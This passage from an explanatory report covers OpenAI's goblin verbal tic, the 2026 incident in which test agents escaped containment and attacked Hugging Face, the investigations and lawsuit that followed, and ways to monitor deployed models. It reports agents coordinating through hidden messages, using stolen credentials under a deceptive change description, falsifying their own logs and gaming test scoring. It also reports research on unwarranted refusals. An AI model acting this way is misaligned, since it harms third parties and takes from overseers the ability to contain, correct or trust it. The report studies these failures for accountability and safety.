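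These last two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best public evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* points out that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It discouraged the references without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users delete the instruction and bring the references back.

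The episode shows that a fault in training can persist long after developers find its cause. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, but correcting a reward affects users only once they have a model trained after the correction. During the flattery episode, OpenAI could restore an earlier version within a day. Here the earlier versions had a milder form of the same habit, so a rollback would have removed the newer model's improvements and still left some mentions of goblins.

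The account of 29 April came too early to show whether the corrected training worked. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers models available on 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases. Filtering out words may also not be enough. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) cites research on "subliminal learning", in which language models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. If a habit of mentioning goblins can spread this way, deleting every sentence that mentions them might not remove the habit.

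### What people outside OpenAI could find

The published Codex prompt gave outsiders their clearest clue, and *Wired* reported on it the day before OpenAI explained the habit. Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, then plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about 'goblins'* reports that Arena had no instruction against goblins and saw the increase in GPT-5.5. Arena's data, which OpenAI didn't control, supports OpenAI's claim that the habit was in the model.

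Finding the cause from outside OpenAI was much harder. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about an hour of tests on five GPT models, usually with ten attempts at each question. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. In 50 conversations about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins twice. The post takes this as evidence against an origin in training on human feedback and slightly favours the idea that coding personas brought the habit out.

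The post also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their taste. He was right about an exaggerated reward, but OpenAI's account concerns the reward for one personality and doesn't mention raters who liked goblins.

The tests were unlikely to reveal the habit. A one-word answer has no room for a metaphor, and if a habit affects 1% of answers, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in 50 attempts. A commenter on the post had accidentally created better conditions for finding it. This user had told ChatGPT to have a wry sense of humour and praised its first mention of a goblin, and then got goblins and tiny hats every other turn.

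In OpenAI's investigation, access to data seems to have mattered more than the size of the team. The investigators needed user traffic sorted by personality, the scores from training and the fine-tuning data. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, but one researcher with access to all three might have managed most of the work. The first count included the words because of one researcher's hunch.

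OpenAI published its explanation more than five months after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026), it adopted a policy in September 2026 of reporting misaligned behaviour sooner, even if it has not explained or fixed the problem. With earlier reports, outsiders would at least know which behaviour to count.

### Narrow training with wider effects

Other research has found that training aimed at one trait can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, sometimes with more serious results than a word habit. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models also endorsed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their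 scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a developer relying on those would have missed these problems.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and a model may also learn accidental features of a batch. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers think something in the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. They also cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that misaligned behaviour can spread well beyond the flawed training that produced it.

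To find such faults before users do, Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF:

1. A person describes the fault to look for, such as refusing harmless requests.
2. One model writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as "the query is in Russian".
3. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
4. The tool gives more weight to features that appear in high-scoring cases and repeats the process, typically for up to 20 rounds.

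In the search for unwarranted refusals, all 75 final cases for GPT-5.1 showed the fault, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily a determined search can find the fault, and ordinary users would encounter it far less often. SURF also needs someone to describe the fault first, and it is hard to imagine a developer searching for unwarranted mentions of goblins before anyone had noticed them.

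A second tool, TURF, traces a bad answer back to the training data. It identifies a feature of the prompt that seems to have triggered the answer, then looks for training examples that pair the same feature with the same behaviour. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public, and traced many of its faults to identifiable patterns in that data. They also removed data to test whether those patterns were the cause, the kind of check missing from OpenAI's account. Many of the patterns that Tülu 3 learned in supervised fine-tuning survived later reinforcement learning, so developers can't count on further training to remove a habit learned from the data. Outsiders can't repeat this work on ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

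## The investigations of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

People outside OpenAI had to take much of its explanation of the goblins on trust. A far more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment during an internal test of hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time, OpenAI let three outside researchers read internal records as part of their investigation. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a security firm also investigated, and California sued OpenAI in November.

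The agents were part of an OpenAI evaluation rather than a customer product. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a more restricted form.

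The case therefore can't show how often customers would encounter such behaviour. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running the models with its products' harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold, though it calls some of these results preliminary. The case is more useful as evidence about investigations. There were no customers to complain, so any warning had to come from OpenAI's staff, its alarms or the victim.

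### Three warnings before the attack

The fullest account of what the company knew is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, along with a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
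| 27 June | An alarm reports suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | Security staff, who rebuild the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops them |
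| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alarm reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |

The June decision is easier to defend than it looks in a table. A test of hacking skills is likely to set off security alarms. If it sets off 50 in a month and only one matters, a responder who stops the test for every alarm will stop it unnecessarily 49 times.

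The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders had proof that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the responders blocked the weaknesses they had found, and that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The agents were back on the internet the next day. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the criticism that the security team clearly knew what the agents were exploiting but didn't add monitoring. Blocking a known weakness is a sensible repair for faulty software, but it offers less protection against agents searching for weaknesses, because they may find another.

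### Why the warnings did not reach the right people

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling the July outage did not know about the messages between agents or understand why they mattered.

This is surprising, because people at the company had apparently come across the messages at least twice. One team saw them in May. According to the technical report, the staff who investigated the alarm on 27 June linked it to agents using an improvised message board. Either those staff knew about the messages and the information went no further, or the report's account of the alarm includes things OpenAI learned later. OpenAI doesn't say what the staff recorded at the time.

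After OpenAI described the incident at a security conference in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages in early July and stopped agents from posting them. Three weeks later, however, OpenAI wrote that the repair had cleared the message board only as a side effect. Finding the messages, deleting them and restarting the tests would have been a worse mistake than deleting them without understanding what they were.

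OpenAI has said little about why the information wasn't passed on, and in August it was still reviewing its procedures. It does say that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it adds that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

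A plausible explanation is that each team's response, though reasonable, gives it little reason to contact the other. A researcher who sees an agent break a rule during training may treat it as cheating, which OpenAI describes as a common problem there. A security engineer who finds a compromised service looks for the flaw that let the intruder in.

The teams failed to coordinate, and a single owner might have prevented this. Someone who received both the researchers' observations and the security alarms, and who could stop the test, would have had a strong reason to stop it by 5 July. OpenAI's reforms partly address this problem by defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause the work. Under the planned rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

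OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a future one.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that another agent escaped its environment during training on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is correct, the company had become much faster at noticing a problem but was still slow to act on it.

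### How OpenAI connected the attack to its agents

Accounts conflict on who discovered OpenAI's involvement. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had found the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the company didn't notice the attack as it happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it.

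The technical report supports part of each version. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, but over a later attack on the company's internal systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face told them that it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

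OpenAI therefore found the link partly because its agents went on to attack OpenAI itself. If they had stopped on 13 July, the alarm that started OpenAI's investigation would not have sounded. Hugging Face already had the server name and might well have identified the source on its own. The companies compared evidence about 55 days after the internal team saw the first signs, around 26 May, and 23 days after the June alarm.

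By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had also told federal authorities.

### What each investigator could see

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its key findings and advise on improvements. It also invited researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had already released a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

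| Investigators | Task | Access and evidence | Time | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | Reconstruct the incident and explain why safeguards failed | Internal systems, agents' records and training data | 19 July to 26 August, with some reviews continuing | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents combined to cause the behaviour |
| CrowdStrike | Check key findings and advise on changes | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI reports none separately |
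| Hugging Face | Stop the attack and find out what it had reached | Its own systems, with about 17,600 recovered actions | Report out by 29 July | The agents appeared to want test solutions; the only customer content they accessed was five datasets |
| METR and Redwood researchers | Answer seven agreed questions about the agents | About 1,300 agent records and over 70,000 messages and files | Six days on site | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |

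CrowdStrike's role is the hardest to assess. The technical report describes the company as one of the experts hired to help OpenAI's outside lawyers. Such work is often confidential, and readers can't tell which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any.

The other investigators' access affected what they could learn about motive. Hugging Face could see which material the agents had sought and inferred that they wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scoring software to reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, though OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this.

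Better protection for the answers would have done little to prevent an attack by agents that already had them. OpenAI's documents differ on whether the agents did. The technical report describes them as looking for solutions online, while the summary says that most already had the correct answer.

OpenAI's most informative evidence about the cause is a count. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other, since

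(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The association is strong, but agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the messages.

Outsiders identified another possible cause without seeing any internal records. Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors examined the scoring rules and found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, so cheating carried no extra penalty. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that Knox considers this a probable reason for the behaviour.

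### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. They agreed their terms with OpenAI on 29 July and took no payment. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and two more in mid-August.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. At first, the researchers had about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily miss agents that exchanged messages but didn't take part in the attack. On the third visit they received 1,196 records, including some they had already seen, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their records covered the agents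 that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out one of the most useful experiments, putting the model back in a similar situation and changing one condition at a time.

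The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the messages that staff had seen in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It included the June alarm and the July outage, but the questions concerned the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's response to it. The researchers also had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

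OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it, and they wrote that it had not. OpenAI withheld some details about how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the researchers' private report to the company.

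### Unreliable records and an unreliable analyst

Many of the agents' records were millions of tokens long. If the records averaged 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The researchers say they noticed no lies in its analysis but might not have detected them. They did find ordinary errors. The model once missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and once invented differences between two sets of records.

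GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

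Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably have had to let confidential records leave its systems. The other model might also have made similar mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand, but their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so they had to trust much of it without checking. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their descriptions of what particular agents were trying to do.

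The records were also open to doubt, because agents had inserted false entries in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. The researchers found only small, obvious cases, but note that more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect. OpenAI copied the message log on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that held it. The researchers think agents are unlikely to have altered the log in any important way, partly because the agents had little reason to.

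OpenAI's technical report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered records, unless OpenAI keeps another set of logs that it didn't give the researchers. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and the researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

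Hugging Face's evidence provides a partial check on OpenAI's account, because it came from a different company's systems. For example, Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's records are consistent with that. There is no comparable outside record of what happened within OpenAI.

### The dispute over independence

Calls for disclosure began within days of OpenAI's announcement. According to Fortune (2026), the company responded that it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish the results.

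Some readers were still dissatisfied when the reports came out. One welcomed OpenAI's decision to let the researchers in but said the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. The critic asked why the inquiry covered only a few days in July, even though agents had also taken control of OpenAI's own systems, and why it didn't examine how the behaviour originated.

The researchers disclosed these limits but still called the work an excellent precedent. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and said the company supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI calls the work an independent investigation and has since cited its publication of independent reports in its defence against California.

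It is fair to call the researchers' conclusions about the agents independent. The researchers published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including the altered records. But OpenAI set the dates, supplied the evidence and had to approve the questions. No one outside the company examined why its staff had failed to pass on the warnings, the part of the incident where OpenAI had most reason to protect itself. By contrast, the NTSB lets companies help establish the facts of a crash but decides for itself what to investigate.

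The researchers also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They say this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how much milder this made the report. But a company that expects a hostile report may decide to admit no outside investigators, and then the public would have only the company's account.

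### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

In July, shortly before its researchers first visited OpenAI, METR set out what it thought a full investigation required. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which AI companies would keep systematic records of cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

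An investigation would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. It would then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's remedies addressed them. Compared with this proposal, the researchers' access at OpenAI was good for the first task and almost non-existent for the second:

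| Access METR asked for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete records | About 1,300 records, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI's own investigation of training found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. In some cases, training had rewarded such behaviour. This makes training a likely contributing cause, but, as in the flattery and goblin cases, OpenAI does not describe retraining a model without those rewards to confirm it.

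METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower inquiry to publish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits the description of a narrower inquiry fairly well. It would be a poor substitute for the full investigation if companies came to treat it as sufficient.

There is also a case for a larger programme that investigates incidents at several companies. METR's May 2026 report on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A single team investigating several of these could compare causes across companies, which a developer's own staff can't easily do.

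METR has some interest in its own proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate for such work. Some people would prefer a permanent public body for AI, modelled on the NTSB. Such a board could choose its own dates and questions, and it wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. But it would still depend heavily on the developer's engineers. Even at OpenAI, where staff were helpful, the researchers needed three visits to get a reasonably complete set of records. On the last visit, they discovered they had misunderstood a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages.

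### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was examining OpenAI and Anthropic in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* was published.

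The suit addresses how OpenAI handled the warnings, which the METR and Redwood researchers could not address. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's admission about early signals supports the claim that it missed some. The published reports don't show whether anyone ignored signs, because they don't reveal what particular employees knew and decided.

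State investigators have already obtained information that the public didn't have. According to the complaint, OpenAI told them it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these were necessarily successful attacks, and some of the unreported cases may have been minor. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI evidently answered at least some of the state's questions, since the higher figure came from the company.

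OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the state (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

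A central disagreement is whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The technical report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's description would have been reasonable in early May, when cheating by models was familiar but a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on another company had no known precedent. But by 5 July, agents had exchanged messages, reached the internet and taken over an internal service. OpenAI could have seen from this that the environment was failing to contain them, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

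A lawsuit can compel answers, but it also gives companies a reason to be less candid. OpenAI's postmortem lacks the legal protection that NTSB reports have, and the state is using the company's own account of what went wrong in its case. OpenAI's lawyers may well advise the company to leave sentences like the one about hindsight out of its next postmortem.

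## How deployed models are monitored

Developers have no agreed method for monitoring an AI system after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out the difficulties for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with officials, developers, customers and outside evaluators. They then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme, and arrived at six categories of monitoring. The examples in this table are not theirs:

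| Category | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Requests go to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its answers good? | ChatGPT flatters its users |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A spammer runs hundreds of accounts |
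| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | A chatbot omits a warning that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | A writing assistant makes everyone's reports alike |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected human factors. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in 2025, which is consistent with that interpretation.

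Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards, reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and agreed thresholds for when a change in a measure required action. They found gradual decline hard to detect and logs hard to combine across many systems. Some also mentioned the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff.

These are opinions, and the publication doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. It puts attendance at over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The literature review ended in June 2025, before most of the incidents discussed here, but several of the gaps appeared again in those incidents.

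### Choosing what to measure

Monitoring has roughly seven steps: choose measures, sample the traffic, score it, compare scores across subsets, raise an alarm, contain the fault and keep the evidence. Each is harder when a system gives fluent wrong answers. Suppose an airline updates its chatbot, which then tells some customers they have 30 days to claim a refund when they have 14. The answers are prompt and polite, and the software reports no error.

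An airline with a customer service chatbot will probably monitor what it already records, such as crashes, response times and the length of chats. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. All three measures would look normal even if the chatbot gave customers wrong answers about refunds. The airline could measure the accuracy of those answers, but only if somebody thought of refunds beforehand.

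Grading every answer is expensive, so most companies would grade a sample. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate but contains few examples of unusual requests. If one in a thousand requests to an airline's model concerns refunds, a sample of 10,000 will include about ten. The airline could sample more refund requests and give each one less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

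Voluntary feedback is also a sample, but users choose whether to be in it. A workshop participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 users are unhappy, and that 10% of the unhappy users and 1% of the others respond. The company gets 200 complaints and 980 favourable responses, so 17% of the feedback is negative. If a widely shared post then prompts twice as many unhappy users to respond, the negative share rises to 29% even though the product has not changed.

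User complaints can also underrepresent some failures. Customers who believe a chatbot's wrong refund deadline have no reason to complain until the airline rejects their claim, perhaps weeks later, and they may never connect the rejection with the chatbot.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

Developers need a way to check whether each sampled answer is right. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as a grader. If an airline's chatbot wrongly says the refund period is 30 days, a grader without access to the airline's refund policy can't detect the error and may give the answer full marks for clarity.

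Even a good grader produces misleading numbers when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are faulty, and the grader catches 90% of the faulty answers but also flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 90 faulty answers and 999 good ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the fault then becomes twice as common, the number of flags rises by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. People can get a better estimate by checking the flagged answers, if they know the right answers themselves.

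The next step is to compare different parts of the traffic, because an overall average can hide a severe fault that affects only a small part, as it did with Claude's misrouted requests. The airline would need to know the chatbot version, language and server for each answer. If separate systems store those details without a shared identifier for each request, nobody can make the comparison.

Comparing the weeks before and after an update is also less reliable than it looks. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in successive GPT-5-series models and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation. An A/B test avoids much of this problem.

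### Twelve false alarms a day

An alarm sounds when a measure leaves its usual range. Suppose that a company checks 50 measures every hour, and that each check has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The company should expect

50 × 24 × 0.01 = 12

false alarms a day. If several measures tend to move together, the alarms will come in bunches, but the average will still be 12. At 20 minutes each, they would take up four hours of somebody's day. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

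A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of small changes. The table assumes that each measure varies randomly from hour to hour, following a normal distribution. A small fault shifts the measure by one standard deviation of its hourly values, and a large fault by five.

| Check | False alarms from 50 measures | Average time to detect a small fault | Average time to detect a large fault |
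|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, 1% false-alarm rate | 12 a day | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| Hourly, 0.01% false-alarm rate | One every 8 days | 13 days | About 1 hour |
| Daily average, 0.01% false-alarm rate | One every 200 days | About 1 day | 1 day |

With the stricter hourly check, a small fault goes unnoticed for nearly two weeks on average. Averaging over a day cancels out much of the random variation, so the same fault stands out, but the company has to wait a day to learn of a disaster. The company can sensibly use both, with strict hourly checks for large faults and daily averages for small ones.

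People ask different questions at night and at weekends, and unusual traffic can last all day. A company that ignores these patterns will get more false alarms than the calculation suggests.

### Containing a fault and keeping the evidence

After a real alarm, the company has to limit the harm, often before it knows the cause. The airline might roll back the update or send refund questions to a person. Staff then have to grade a new batch of answers to find out whether a rollback worked, because wrong answers, unlike crashes, don't produce errors that staff can see stop. They also have to give the right deadline to customers who already received the wrong one.

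Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do about an anomaly, and asked who could act on one. They also pointed out that a developer can't retract an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

Containing a failure can destroy evidence. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt an internal service in July 2026, they also cleared the message board its agents had been using. Before rolling back its chatbot, the airline should save the chatbot's version, system prompt and settings, examples of its answers, and any documents it retrieved. Software often creates a record automatically when it crashes, but nothing flags a fluent wrong answer when it occurs. The airline therefore has to keep a sample of ordinary conversations before it knows whether any of them went wrong.

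Skumanich and Kim propose monitoring software that would collect signals such as a sudden rise in output or repeated use of the same text structure, combine them over time and refer unusual patterns to people, who would record their findings and decisions. The software would not track individual users or need to store raw conversations. This protects privacy, but it is also a weakness, because an investigator might see, for example, that answers about refunds had changed and have no conversation to examine. Skumanich and Kim offer the process as a concept and report no tests of it.

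### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has moved some of this work to before release. It described "production evaluations", or tests built from real traffic, in December 2025, and in June 2026 published results for a successor called deployment simulation, the replay method mentioned earlier. It has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep everything that came before each one.
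2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a model to grade the answers for known kinds, and treat the results as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The forecasts could also help with monitoring after release, because they provide an expected rate against which to judge a deviation.

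Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. These four show how much the accuracy varied, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
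| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The forecasts for the first two were very accurate. But the simulation predicted that fabricated facts would become less than half as common, and they became more common.

Deployment simulation did better than OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI says that error rates on such prompts are not representative of average traffic. Across three releases, the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

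The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, according to the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulation's predictions were closer than this assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before release which categories will change this much, so the advantage is hard to use.

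The researchers were unusually open about problems with the test. They revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes, and each correction made the method look worse. They say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though it narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

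Most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulation and the real service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are particularly hard to simulate, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it edited live files or sent real messages. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by its own staff. When this model could consult the original session, the code from that time, past tool results and read-only services, a judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model didn't have these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

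Even with better simulated tools, the method will miss some faults. It replays one answer at a time, so it would probably have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's break. There is also little evidence that it can find new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 launched, but this is one fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they tested the search.

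### Grouping conversations with Clio

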